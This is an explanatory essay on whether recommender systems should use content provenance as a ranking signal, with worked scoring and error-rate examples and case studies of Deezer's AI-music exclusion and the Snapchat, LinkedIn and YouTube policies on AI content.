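# Should content provenance be a ranking signal in recommender systems?

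## How feeds rank items and what provenance can tell them

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a user, including items from accounts the user does not follow. Such systems choose the videos in TikTok's For You feed and YouTube's suggestions, the posts from strangers that appear on Instagram and X, and the next song on a streaming service. Content provenance is the record of who or what made an item, with which tools, and what anyone changed afterwards. Generative AI has made convincing images, video and music cheap to produce, and platforms, researchers and lawmakers now disagree about whether recommenders should use provenance as a ranking signal, meaning a fact that changes an item's place in the order. A platform might lower the ranking of all AI-generated items, or only of those whose makers did not disclose the use of AI. It might instead leave the ranking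 of AI-generated items unchanged and raise photographs that carry a verifiable record of origin.

Ranking determines more of what people see than it once did. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2023 essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* distinguishes three ways a post can spread. In the subscription model, it reaches the author's followers. In the network model, it spreads as people reshare it. In the algorithmic model, it goes to the users predicted to respond, so follower counts hardly matter. Platforms mix all three, but over two decades they have moved steadily towards the algorithmic model.

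### From candidates to a ranked feed

The companies' own descriptions of their feeds differ in detail but share an outline. Software gathers candidate items, applies eligibility rules, predicts how the viewer will react to each one, combines the predictions into a score, and re-orders the result.

Gathering candidates has to be fast because there are so many possible items. X draws them from recent posts by accounts the viewer follows and from a similarity search that matches the viewer's past behaviour against posts from the whole platform. According to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a lightweight model cuts the pool on Facebook to about 1,000 videos, and the system then computes a relevance score for the top 200.

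An eligibility rule decides whether an item may be recommended at all, however appealing it is. TikTok does not recommend videos from users under 16, or videos that its moderation system judges unsuitable for a broad audience. Exclusion from recommendations is milder than removal. Instagram (2022) told creators that posts which break its recommendation guidelines can still reach their followers as usual, though the company tries not to show them to anyone else. Instagram also warns that eligibility does not guarantee an audience. Some checks come late in the process. Meta applies its integrity measures to Facebook videos after scoring them, and X runs a final filter for spam and violence after it has picked the top posts.

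The prediction step is the core of the system. X's model estimates the probability of fifteen reactions to each post, including a like, a reply, a share, a long look, a block and a report. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, platforms settled on reactions because every post shown produces immediate feedback on whether the viewer engaged with it. Companies care about revenue and whether users come back, but they have no good way to tell how showing one post to one person at one moment affects either.

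X publishes its formula for combining these estimates into a final score, which is the sum, over all reactions, of each reaction's weight times its predicted probability. The weights are positive for likes and shares and negative for blocks, mutes and reports. X and TikTok then make adjustments unrelated to the viewer's interest in the individual item. X lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of posts from outside the viewer's network, and TikTok replaces videos that resemble their neighbours too closely, for instance because they use the same sound.

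Provenance could affect ranking by raising or lowering an item's score. Suppose a feed gives a like a weight of 1, a share a weight of 5 and a report a weight of −10. For one viewer, the model predicts a 20% chance that item A gets a like, 3% a share and 0.5% a report, so A scores 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.30. Item B is a photograph with a valid signature from the camera that took it. Its predictions are the same except for an 18% chance of a like, so it scores 0.28. If the platform applies an uplift, multiplying the scores of signed items by 1.1, B rises to 0.308 and passes A. If it instead applies a demotion, cutting A's score by a tenth to 0.27, B also passes A.

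Whether the multiplier changes the ranking depends on how close the scores are and which items are signed. Any uplift above about 1.07 (0.30 divided by 0.28) puts B ahead of A. If B had started at 0.25, the 1.1 uplift would have raised it only to 0.275, and A would have stayed ahead. If both items had signatures, both scores would rise and their order would not change. An uplift of this size therefore acts much like a tiebreaker among items of similar appeal. It also cannot help a signed video that the lightweight model has already dropped from the pool. And since X's formula allows negative totals, simply multiplying a negative score by 1.1 would push the signed item down.

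An eligibility rule applies regardless of these margins. If the platform refuses to recommend synthetic video that its maker has not disclosed as synthetic, and A is such a video, A disappears from recommendations whether it scores 0.30 or 0.90. People who follow A's author may still see it.

Some uplifts have been much larger than 1.1. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, an analysis from CSMaP, a New York University research centre, reports that the code Twitter (now X) published in 2023 could double the scores of paying subscribers' posts, or quadruple them for viewers who already followed those subscribers.

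The effect of a score change on a post's reach is hard to predict. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay includes a simulation of a post that spreads by resharing. When the platform cuts the chance that a user sees the post by 10%, its reach barely changes, but a 20% cut reduces its reach tenfold. The essay advises readers to ignore the exact figures and remember that the effect can be abrupt. A threshold would explain this. If each viewer brings in 1.2 new viewers on average, a 10% cut leaves 1.08 and the post keeps spreading, while a 20% cut leaves 0.96 and its spread dies out. A seemingly mild demotion of synthetic content might therefore do almost nothing to most posts but stop the spread of those that were on the edge of wide circulation.

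### Where provenance information comes from

Before a platform can act on an item's origin it has to learn it, and it has five main sources.

Signed metadata is a record of an item's origin and edits that a camera or editing program attaches to the file and digitally signs. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Records that follow this standard are called Content Credentials. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that tampering with the record invalidates the signature, whereas anyone can rewrite ordinary photo metadata. The record may still have gaps. An editor can change a file without updating its history, as C2PA (2025) acknowledges, and a later signer can then attach a new credential. A valid record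 gives a ranker the signer's identity and assertions.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator inserts in the media and a matching decoder can later recognise. It usually carries provenance information or an identifier that points to a fuller record. Robust watermarks survive some kinds of editing, though Young and colleagues note that those in text are vulnerable to paraphrasing. Limited coverage is a larger problem. As of September 2025, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026, *AI Watermarking*) knew of only three companies that had deployed imperceptible watermarks: Google, Meta and Amazon. Finding a watermark is good evidence that an item is AI-generated, but a platform can infer very little from not finding one.

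Detectors are classifiers that infer from an item alone whether AI made it. They need no cooperation from the creator or the generator's company, which makes them attractive to platforms that accept uploads from anywhere. They are also the source most open to error. Fábrega and colleagues describe them as prone to high false positive rates and easy to evade. OpenAI released one and later took it down. Engadget's *Instagram chief* reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, expects platforms to get worse at identifying AI content as generators improve, and thinks it will be more practical to mark real media at capture.

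Self-disclosure is the creator's own declaration that AI made or altered an item. It can include facts that no file contains, such as that a narrator's voice is cloned or that a person redrew most of a generated image by hand. It is very easy to collect, but a dishonest creator can evade it by staying silent. Platforms often respond to a disclosure by showing viewers an AI label, but they also apply these labels based on other signals.

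Identity checks apply to the account. A platform may ask for a document, a payment or proof that an account belongs to a particular organisation. It can then use the result in ranking as easily as any other fact about the author, and X already retrieves an author's verification status with each candidate post. The check gives the platform someone to hold responsible, but it does not show how that person made a particular item. A verified journalist can post a fabricated clip, and genuine footage can come from an anonymous bystander.

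These sources can support one another. Young and colleagues put most confidence in a signed record, created in a secure environment, together with a watermark whose identifier lets software recover the record if it becomes separated from the content. They recommend that tools for validating provenance consider showing the public only such high-confidence results, and that companies keep weaker signals for forensic investigators. This caution is harder to enforce in ranking, because viewers can see and question a doubtful label but can't see when a doubtful signal has lowered an item's score.

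### Provenance, truth and quality

Suppose a photographer pays actors to play soldiers handing out bread, photographs them with a camera that signs its images, and posts the picture as news. The signature is valid and the record is correct, but the picture misleads viewers. A biology teacher has an image model draw the chambers of the heart, checks the drawing against a textbook, and publishes it. The diagram is synthetic but accurate. A third person posts real footage of an old flood with a caption saying it happened yesterday. The video's record is accurate, but it doesn't cover the false caption.

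All three cases depend on the difference between provenance and authenticity. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) defines provenance as the history of a file, while authenticity concerns, for example, whether the content truthfully represents real events. Young and colleagues use "authentic" more loosely, for media that comes from a camera or microphone, and in that sense the staged photograph qualifies. But they also write that valid provenance data does not prove content true. C2PA likewise describes its credentials as a test of whether the record is well formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on a known trust list.

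If a platform aims to show people better work, an item's origin is at most a rough proxy for quality. A blurred holiday snapshot can have a perfect signed history, and an animator can spend weeks on a film made with generative tools.

The case for using provenance is stronger when an item's form implies something about its origin. Viewers can easily take photorealistic video for a recording, so they may be misled if a model generated it, whereas they would not make that assumption about a cartoon. This is the reasoning behind narrower rules such as the one reported in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026). That rule covers realistic material that users could mistake for a recording, but not clearly stylised work.

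### Two measures of error

Any of the five sources can be wrong, and two figures describe the errors that matter most to creators. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that a system flags as AI-made. Precision is the share of flagged items that are AI-made. People easily confuse the two, but a low false positive rate does not guarantee high precision.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If 1,000 of a service's 10,000 uploads are synthetic, it flags 900 synthetic items and 180 human ones, so its precision is 900 out of 1,080, or about 83%. If only 100 of the 10,000 uploads are synthetic, it flags 90 synthetic items and 198 human ones, and its precision falls to 31%. In general, precision equals sc / (sc + (1 − s)f), where s is the synthetic share of uploads, c is the share of synthetic items that the detector catches and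 f is the false positive rate. A detector that a platform can reasonably act on where synthetic uploads are common may therefore mostly penalize people who uploaded human-made items where synthetic ones are rare.

Neither figure means much without a definition of "AI-made". In 2024 Instagram tagged photographs "Made with AI" when their files contained industry-standard markers from editing software. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) explains that some Photoshop tools wrote such a marker into pictures that AI had hardly touched. The software read the marker correctly, but Instagram mistakenly treated any use of an AI tool as if a model had produced the whole picture, which to the photographer was still a false positive.

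Adversaries can also cause errors deliberately. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. If a feed demotes content that looks synthetic, someone who wants to bury a genuine video has a reason to make it look synthetic.

A rule that only rewards good provenance still has this problem. In the worked example, A lost its place to B although no one had flagged A, and the same would have happened if A were an honest photograph from a camera that cannot sign its images. Young and colleagues worry that viewers will discredit legitimate media without provenance, and an uplift for items with good provenance would also rank such media lower in the feed.

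### What the case for ranking on provenance assumes

The argument for using provenance in ranking rests on four premises, and it can fail at any of them.

The platform must be able to read the signal reliably. Optimists point to digital signatures, a well-tested technology, and to the combination of signatures and watermarks that Young and colleagues favour. Golaszewski and colleagues doubt that the present system is ready. They found approved checking tools that gave contradictory results for the same file. In one case, a researcher used a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, but more than six months later one tool still reported the signature as valid.

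Provenance must also give the ranker useful information. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, argues that signals other than engagement have much unrealised potential to improve results for platforms and society. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues for provenance in particular. It says that evaluators treat all work alike when nobody can see how it was made, so platforms should make human authorship visible in recommendation where feasible. One reason to doubt the value of provenance is that a post's origin doesn't establish its quality. A platform that wants informative posts can try to measure informativeness directly, and Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* already lists a language model's prediction of how informative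 a post is.

Creators have to respond by disclosing or signing rather than evading. The hope is that they value reach enough to change their habits, and Instagram's new rule relies on this by restoring eligibility to anyone who adds the missing label. But *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* points out that producers who profit from passing as human makers have no reason to disclose, and Instagram concedes that some creators do not disclose and that its detection misses items.

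The last premise is that the burden on lawful speech and new kinds of work is acceptable. Supporters observe that demoted and ineligible posts stay online and that followers can still find them. *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, objects that laws on ranking invite government control over the flow of information and raise First Amendment concerns. This objection applies to legislators and much less to a platform's own choices. Creators worry about the platforms themselves. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay notes that reach varies so much from post to post that a demotion is hard for its target to notice, and people whose posts simply did badly sometimes conclude that the platform has suppressed them.

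## Deezer's exclusion of AI-generated music from recommendations

Deezer, a music streaming service based in Paris, says it was the first to bar AI-generated music from its recommendations. Since January 2025 it has run a detector on the tracks it receives. Deezer excludes tracks classified as fully AI-generated from algorithmic recommendations and from its staff's editorial playlists. In June 2025 it added an AI music tag for listeners, which its community manager announced in *Deezer Just Rolled Out the World's First AI Music Tagging System* (Jaime.Deezer, 2025).

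Under this eligibility rule, the tracks stay on the service, where anyone can search for and play them, and genuine plays still earn royalties. Wendel (2026) reports in a company press release, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, that Deezer had excluded more than 42 million tracks by August 2026 and that a switch due by the end of the year will let users hide such music from search as well.

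Deezer has little besides the audio to help it identify AI-generated music. Michigan Public (2025) explains that labels and artists release songs to streaming services through distributors such as DistroKid and TuneCore, which often pass them along without authentication. Any declaration of AI use would have to come through these distributors too.

### Uploads and takedowns

Deezer has published a count of AI uploads every few months. The table draws on the company's releases, including Deezer (2025) for September and Deezer (2025) for November, and on press reports from Gadget Review (*Nearly 50% of New Music on Deezer Is Now AI-Generated*), Music In Africa (*Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*) and VICE (*How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams As AI Music Uploads Reach Millions*). The June 2026 figures come from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).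 The column for other tracks is calculated from the number of AI tracks and their share of uploads.

| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | | | Gadget Review |
| June 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 | Jaime.Deezer |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 | Deezer |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 | Deezer |
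| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 | Music In Africa |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 | VICE |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 | Deezer |

Uploads of AI tracks more than quadrupled between June 2025 and June 2026, while other uploads stayed between roughly 75,000 and 100,000 a day. Based on the detector's results, AI music has added to other uploads without displacing them. The daily counts of AI tracks add up to somewhat under 30 million by August 2026, so the total of 42 million probably includes older tracks already in the catalogue.

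In July 2026 Deezer went beyond excluding AI-generated tracks from recommendations and announced that it would remove those used for streaming fraud and those that nobody had streamed for at least six months.

### How the detector works

Deezer's tool looks for traces that AI music generators leave in the audio. People usually cannot hear these traces, and recorded music rarely contains them. Each generator leaves its own pattern, so the tool can often identify the model that made a track.

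The traces come from the way most generators produce sound. A model creates a compressed representation of the music, and a decoder then expands it into a full waveform in several steps, each of which multiplies the sampling rate. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), which Deezer's research group co-wrote, shows that a step that multiplies a sampling rate of *f* by *k* can leave ⌊*k*/2⌋ + 1 faint peaks of energy, spaced *f* apart in frequency. For example, a step from about 5.5 kHz to 44.1 kHz, where *k* is 8, can leave five peaks, at 0, 5.5, 11, 16.5 and 22 kHz. Stacking several steps produces a denser pattern. The positions of the peaks depend only on the decoder's design, so they stay the same when that design is trained on different music.

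Deezer's researchers published a simple detector in 2025. It averages a track's frequency spectrum over time, subtracts a smooth baseline so that only narrow peaks remain, and keeps the band from 5 to 16 kHz. It then passes the result to a logistic regression, a basic classifier that gives each frequency a weight.

This method detects traces of a decoder, which don't show who wrote the song. In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) ran 25,000 human tracks through nine versions of the decoders and similar tools that generators use, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the results. The "synthetic" examples were therefore human performances that software had rebuilt. Using the same tracks for both classes was meant to keep the classifier from learning that, say, classical music is human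 and rap is synthetic. The classifier was 99.8% accurate, and it also recognised 99.9% of snippets from a real text-to-music generator. A detector trained this way would presumably flag a human performance that had passed through such a decoder for some other reason, such as AI-assisted processing in the studio.

Deezer tags albums instead of individual tracks, which it says reduces errors further. Whether it does depends on how Deezer combines the results. If several tracks must be flagged before the tag appears, one error won't get an album tagged. If one flagged track were enough, a human album of ten tracks would have ten chances of being tagged by mistake. Errors within an album are probably not independent either, since its tracks often share a studio and software, and a single has no other tracks to compare. Album tags are also a little less useful to listeners. One user complained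 on Deezer's forum that the tag was visible on an album's page but not on the song itself, which doesn't help someone shuffling a playlist.

### Errors at 180,000 tracks a day

Deezer says its tool misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human tracks. Some 90,000 tracks of each kind arrive daily, so the tool would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than 9 human tracks a day. About 99.99% of flagged tracks would be AI-generated, but up to nearly 3,300 human tracks a year would still be wrongly flagged.

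Outside tests of the published detector have found much higher error rates. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven detectors on 361,166 tracks, including output from ten generators. Its version of Deezer's method wrongly flagged 2.0% of human tracks and missed 2.8% of AI ones. At Deezer's volume, those rates would mean 1,800 false flags and about 2,500 misses a day. Precision would still be 98% despite the many human tracks wrongly flagged, because half of all uploads are AI-generated.

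False flags became more common on unfamiliar music. Liu and colleagues ran the detectors on 8,672 tracks that musicians had uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, when none of these generators existed. Deezer's method flagged 5.6% of them, the lowest rate of any detector they reported. Several neural networks that had been almost perfect on the main test flagged more than 40%.

In *ArtifactBench*, Oh (2026) measured a 7% false positive rate for the public Deezer detector, with 2% on Free Music Archive tracks and 21% on a few dozen web recordings chosen to be difficult. The detector caught 97% of tracks from the generator Suno and 88% from Udio, but only a third of those from a mixed collection of other generators. These results call for some caution because Oh works for the company whose detector came first in the comparison.

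Neither study refutes Deezer's figures. Liu and colleagues write that Deezer uses the published method in its own tool, but Oh points out that the public code is not the production detector, and a company with far more training data could well do better. Still, Deezer's stated false positive rate is at most a two-hundredth of the rate Liu and colleagues measured. A rate that low is also hard to check, because a tester would have to run about 30,000 verified human tracks without a false flag to be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 10,000.

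Deliberate editing is a bigger weakness. When Liu and colleagues shifted the pitch of AI tracks up or down by one or two semitones and changed their speed by 10%, Deezer's method missed 93.6% of them. MP3 compression alone raised the miss rate to 12.3%. The theory explains this failure, since speeding a track up by 10% moves a peak from 5.5 kHz to about 6 kHz, where it no longer matches the pattern the classifier detects.

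Dugelay and colleagues found a partial remedy. A speed change multiplies every frequency by the same factor, which shifts the whole pattern along a logarithmic scale without changing its shape. Their detector slides a reference pattern along that scale until it finds the best match, which also shows how much the speed was changed. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged tracks that are AI-generated with the share of AI tracks caught. When both detectors were trained on altered tracks, the new one scored 0.986 on speed-altered songs from Suno's version 5, and the older design scored 0.675. The new detector scored only 0.279 on pitch-shifted songs.

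Detectors can also miss music from generators they weren't trained on. Liu and colleagues trained each detector on nine generators and tested it on the tenth. Deezer's method missed 1.7% of tracks when the tenth generator was Suno, 61% when it was Udio, and 97% when it was Google's Lyria RealTime. Deezer says it can add almost any generator for which it has example tracks, and that it has made progress on detecting unfamiliar ones. Afchar and colleagues think this work will never be finished, and compare it to updating antivirus software. They also noticed that their classifier labeled a track as human by default when it detected no familiar traces.

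This default protects musicians, since an unfamiliar human recording is less likely to be falsely flagged. But the rule mostly affects people who upload a generator's output unaltered, including hobbyists with nothing to hide, while someone who knows enough to shift the pitch may still be recommended as a human artist. Deezer's published figures, including those on listening, cover only the AI music its detector recognises.

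### What low listening can show

Fully AI-generated tracks make up more than half of uploads to Deezer on some days but only 1 to 3% of streams. Deezer says their share of streams is small because it excludes them from recommendations and playlists. Since the policy partly causes the low share, that share can't be used to justify the policy as evidence that listeners don't want the tracks.

Deezer found that 43% of users who joined from rival services already had AI-generated music in their playlists (Terroy, Reuters, June 2026). *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) puts the share at nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined in October. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users believed that their playlists contained none. AI music therefore reaches many people who do not notice it, but these figures do not measure how much they play it, because one track in a large library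 is enough to count.

Some AI acts have found audiences. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* mentions Xania Monet and Breaking Rust, two openly AI-made projects that reached the Billboard charts. It also describes a survey by the research company Luminate in which net interest in AI music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, though about a third of respondents were indifferent. In Deezer's survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, while 61% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity.

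What people say about AI music may not predict what they play when they can't tell it from human-made music. A service could test this by making a random sample of AI tracks eligible for recommendation again, excluding fraudulent plays, and comparing the tracks' skip and save rates with those of human-made tracks in the same genre. Deezer can't make this comparison under its current policy because it excludes AI tracks from recommendations.

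### Fraud as the target

Deezer's main argument for acting against AI music is fraud. Many services divide a pool of money among artists by their share of all plays, so a fraudster can profit by uploading songs and having bots play them. If a €1,000 pool covers a million genuine plays and bots add 250,000 more, each genuine play earns a fifth less. AI generators make this scheme cheap to run on a large scale. VICE reports that Michael Smith used bots and hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs to take more than $8 million from streaming platforms.

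According to Deezer, up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Deezer removes fraudulent streams from the royalty pool. If the 85% figure still holds, genuine streams of AI tracks make up about 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams.

AI origin is therefore a strong warning sign of fraud, but a poor way to find it. By Deezer's figures, fraudulent plays of AI tracks make up at most about 0.9 to 2.6% of all streams, while fraud of every kind makes up 8%. So at least two-thirds of fraudulent plays went to tracks that Deezer does not classify as AI, though some of those may be AI tracks that its detector missed. The 85% fraud rate also applies to streams, not to tracks or uploaders. In its 2025 release on tagging, Deezer said that most of the AI tracks it receives are never streamed, so the maker of a typical AI track may have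 done nothing wrong.

Deezer can detect manipulated streams directly, whatever the origin of the music, and refuse to pay for them. Bots do not need recommendations to find their songs, so once Deezer has removed their plays from the royalty pool, its exclusion rule mostly prevents genuine listening. The rule might still hinder fraud by denying fraudsters real listeners to hide among. But Deezer calls it a first step towards making sure that AI tracks do not dilute the royalty pool. That goal goes beyond preventing fraud, and reflects a decision that human musicians should not have to share the money with synthetic ones. Many people would support that decision. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 69% thought that payouts for fully AI-generated music should be lower. But the decision needs a separate defence, because the 85% figure does not justify it.

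### When the tag is wrong

Some of the complaints on Deezer's forum come from people who use AI generators for part of the work. One songwriter described writing a song's melody and lyrics, registering the copyright years ago, and paying singers whose performances were disappointing. The songwriter then had an AI tool cover the song and added a human harmony, and Deezer tagged the result as fully AI-generated. The detector probably classified the audio correctly, but the label misrepresented the authorship, much as Instagram's "Made with AI" label did on retouched photographs. Liu and colleagues found that Deezer's method caught about 63% of human compositions that an AI model had reworked, which suggests that whether such a song gets tagged is a matter of luck.

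Musicians whose work is wrongly flagged as AI-generated can have trouble finding someone able to correct the mistake. In *How does iMusician evaluate and label tracks that use AI*, the musician Rafael Elias says that his distributor kept flagging his recordings of Tuvan throat singing, although he used AI only for technical processing such as mastering. He quotes a reply from Deezer that referred him to his distributor for questions about labelling. iMusician, another distributor, told him that the platforms make the final decision. By contrast, Spotify notifies anyone it classes as an AI Persona and offers an appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026).

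Where artists can appeal, they usually have to supply the proof. In *My release was flagged as AI-generated. How do I prove it isn't?*, the distributor Ditto Music asks for social media accounts with a long history, footage of live performances, press coverage and project files. An established band can provide all of these, but a teenager recording alone may have only the project files. Wieduwilt reports in *Real artist's song flagged as AI and deleted from Apple Music* that Ditto pulled a song by the independent artist JKLN from several services after it was wrongly flagged as AI-generated, although she had written, recorded and mixed it herself.

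A wrong tag can also spread to other services. Deezer has licensed its detector to other companies since January 2026, and Billboard uses it to identify AI tracks in its charts. The monitoring service artist.tools, which published *My track is flagged as AI-generated*, copies the flags that streaming platforms publish, including Deezer's, and gives a song with AI mastering the same badge as a fully generated one.

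Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, warn that false positives can cause musicians irreparable financial and reputational harm. They recommend using detection scores as one signal for a human reviewer, not as the sole basis for automatic enforcement. Deezer excludes tagged music automatically, so a new artist whose album it wrongly tags loses recommendations that might have brought new listeners. After six months without a stream, the tracks qualify for removal under the July 2026 policy.

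## Demotion by origin and by quality at Snapchat, LinkedIn and YouTube

Deezer refuses to recommend AI-made tracks regardless of their quality. In 2026 Snapchat, LinkedIn and YouTube all acted against low-effort AI material, but only Snapchat, like Deezer, refuses to recommend items solely because AI made them. LinkedIn limits the spread of posts that it finds generic. YouTube looks for mass production across a whole channel, and cuts off the channel's income or closes it.

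| | Snapchat | LinkedIn | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the platform judges | Whether AI made the whole video | Whether a post seems AI-written and lacks a point of view | Whether a channel's videos are repetitive or templated |
| Evidence | Software, human reviewers and user reports | A classifier trained with staff editors, and member reports | Software and reviewers who sample the channel |
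| Consequence | No recommendation in Spotlight | Post stays mostly within the author's network | Loss of income, or termination |
| Appeal | General moderation appeals | None reported | Appeal, or a new application after a few months |

### Snapchat's test of origin

On 31 July 2026 Snap, which owns Snapchat, announced that wholly AI-generated videos were no longer eligible for recommendation in Spotlight, the app's public feed of short videos. Search Engine Journal notes that the company had set out the plan in April. Tubefilter's *Snapchat won’t let creators monetize fully AI-generated videos* (2026) reports that creators also cannot earn money from these videos.

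In *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight*, Snap justifies the change by citing the spread of low-quality, repetitive AI material. The rule is listed under "Quality" in Snap's *Content Guidelines for Recommendation Eligibility* (2024, since amended), beside blurry footage and missing audio. But it applies regardless of quality, so a well-made AI film is as ineligible as a careless one. Disclosure makes no difference either, as Engadget's *Snapchat is cracking down on AI slop in Spotlight* points out, so creators gain no reach in Spotlight by being honest.

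Other rules on the same list already exclude much of what people dislike about AI video. Snap does not recommend unoriginal clips or near-copies that one account posts repeatedly. It also does not recommend misleading manipulated media, even when the deception is harmless, and its example is a doctored cover image showing a snake the size of a bus. The AI rule therefore matters most for videos that the other rules would allow, such as an original fairy tale whose maker generated every shot and labelled it as AI.

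Snap says it moderates with a mix of technology, human review and user reports. It gives no error rate for AI detection and concedes that no detection system is perfect. The guideline also doesn't define "wholly", so a creator who writes and records narration for generated pictures can't be sure whether it covers the video. Snap may reduce the reach of an account that repeatedly breaks the eligibility guidelines, so if the detector kept misclassifying one animator's style as AI-generated, the animator's other videos could lose reach too.

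For appeals, Snap refers creators to its general moderation page. A dispute over origin at least concerns a fact, so an animator can show a reviewer project files and early sketches.

### LinkedIn's test of perspective

LinkedIn announced its measures in May 2026. The Decoder's *LinkedIn's war on AI slop is not just a policy update* reports that the company worked with its own editorial team to train a detector for content that "appears to be generated by AI and lacks clear perspective". Such posts mostly stay within the author's network. LinkedIn still welcomes AI-assisted posts that contain original ideas.

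In principle, this combination of tests spares a thoughtful post that a model drafted and a dull one that a person wrote, but LinkedIn has to infer AI authorship from style. The Next Web mentions one pattern that LinkedIn singled out, "it's not X, it's Y", which people used long before chatbots did. LinkedIn also targets recycled "thought leadership" and engagement bait, which people can produce without AI.

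On 30 July, LinkedIn added a button marked "Seems like AI slop" that lets members report posts. In *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes the chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, who said that slop is hard to define and its definition changes, so the reports help LinkedIn tune its models. Members may click the button because they believe AI produced the post, but they may equally be bored by it or dislike its author. According to TechCentral.ie, LinkedIn will not reveal exactly how reports affect a post's reach, though Srinivasan said that several factors count and that the company designed the tool to prevent abuse.

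LinkedIn is also adding a notice to each post's analytics that shows authors when other members have reported the post as slop. Most demoted authors learn less than this. But the notice doesn't show whether the classifier has limited the post, and press reports describe no way to contest the decision. An appeal would be difficult anyway, since an author can't easily convince someone who found a post generic that it has a clear perspective.

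LinkedIn uses a different kind of evidence against automation. Srinivasan said the company blocks hundreds of thousands of automated slop comments a day. It can identify them from an account's behavior, such as posting faster than anyone could type, without judging the quality of each comment.

### The missing half of LinkedIn's 94%

In early tests, LinkedIn's system correctly flagged generic content 94% of the time. This presumably means it caught 94 of every 100 posts that LinkedIn's editors considered generic, since whether a post is generic is a matter of judgment. LinkedIn has not published a false positive rate, whereas Deezer reports one of less than 1 in 10,000 for its music detector.

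As a hypothetical example, suppose the system also flags 6% of human posts, making it 94% accurate on both human posts and generic AI text. If 400 of every 1,000 posts are generic AI text, it flags 376 of them along with 36 of the 600 human posts, so its precision is about 91%. If only 100 of the 1,000 are generic AI text, it flags 94 of them along with 54 human posts, and precision falls to about 64%. More than a third of the posts LinkedIn held back would then be human posts flagged by mistake. If the system flagged only 1% of human posts, precision would be about 98% in the first case and 91% in the second.

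Precision describes how well the policy works overall, but an individual author faces the false positive rate. At 6%, someone who posts every week would lose the wider audience for about three posts a year, however much slop other people publish. The detector would probably wrongly flag people whose natural style resembles a chatbot's far more often than others.

The best available figure for the share of AI text comes from Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector. According to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram analysed roughly a million posts that users of its browser extension saw on five platforms over two months. It classed about 40% of LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words as fully AI-written, and about 30% of shorter ones. Pangram's chief executive thinks the true share is higher, because people who install such an extension probably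 avoid AI posters. But LinkedIn wants to limit only generic AI posts, so the share that matters for precision could be well below 40%.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that more than a million people used the button in its first two weeks, and that members viewed 40% less of what LinkedIn classed as AI slop than a few weeks earlier. We would expect such a fall if LinkedIn simply stopped recommending posts that its classifier flags, even if a third of those posts were good. People posting might also have learned to avoid the patterns that trigger the classifier, in which case members would see as much slop as before in a different style.

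LinkedIn could check this by asking members, before and after the change, to rate a random sample of the posts in their feeds, flagged or not. It could also estimate the missing error rate by having independent readers judge a sample of flagged posts without seeing the flag.

### YouTube's test of mass production

YouTube's rule against "inauthentic content" mostly concerns money. Channels that break it cannot earn a share of advertising income through the YouTube Partner Program. Until mid-2026, YouTube defined the term as mass-produced or repetitive material, such as videos that follow a template with little variation or are easy to replicate at scale. YouTube adopted the term in July 2025 to replace "repetitious content". PPC Land's *Google clarifies YouTube monetization policies amid creator confusion* quotes the company's position that its monetisation policies apply "regardless of how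 the content was made".

YouTube's reviewers cannot watch every upload, so they may look at a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, the videos that account for most of its watch time, and its titles and descriptions. They judge the channel as a whole, which makes sense because repetition only shows across several videos, but it also makes mistakes more harmful. A wrongly flagged LinkedIn author loses the wider audience for a post, while a YouTube creator can lose the income from years of work.

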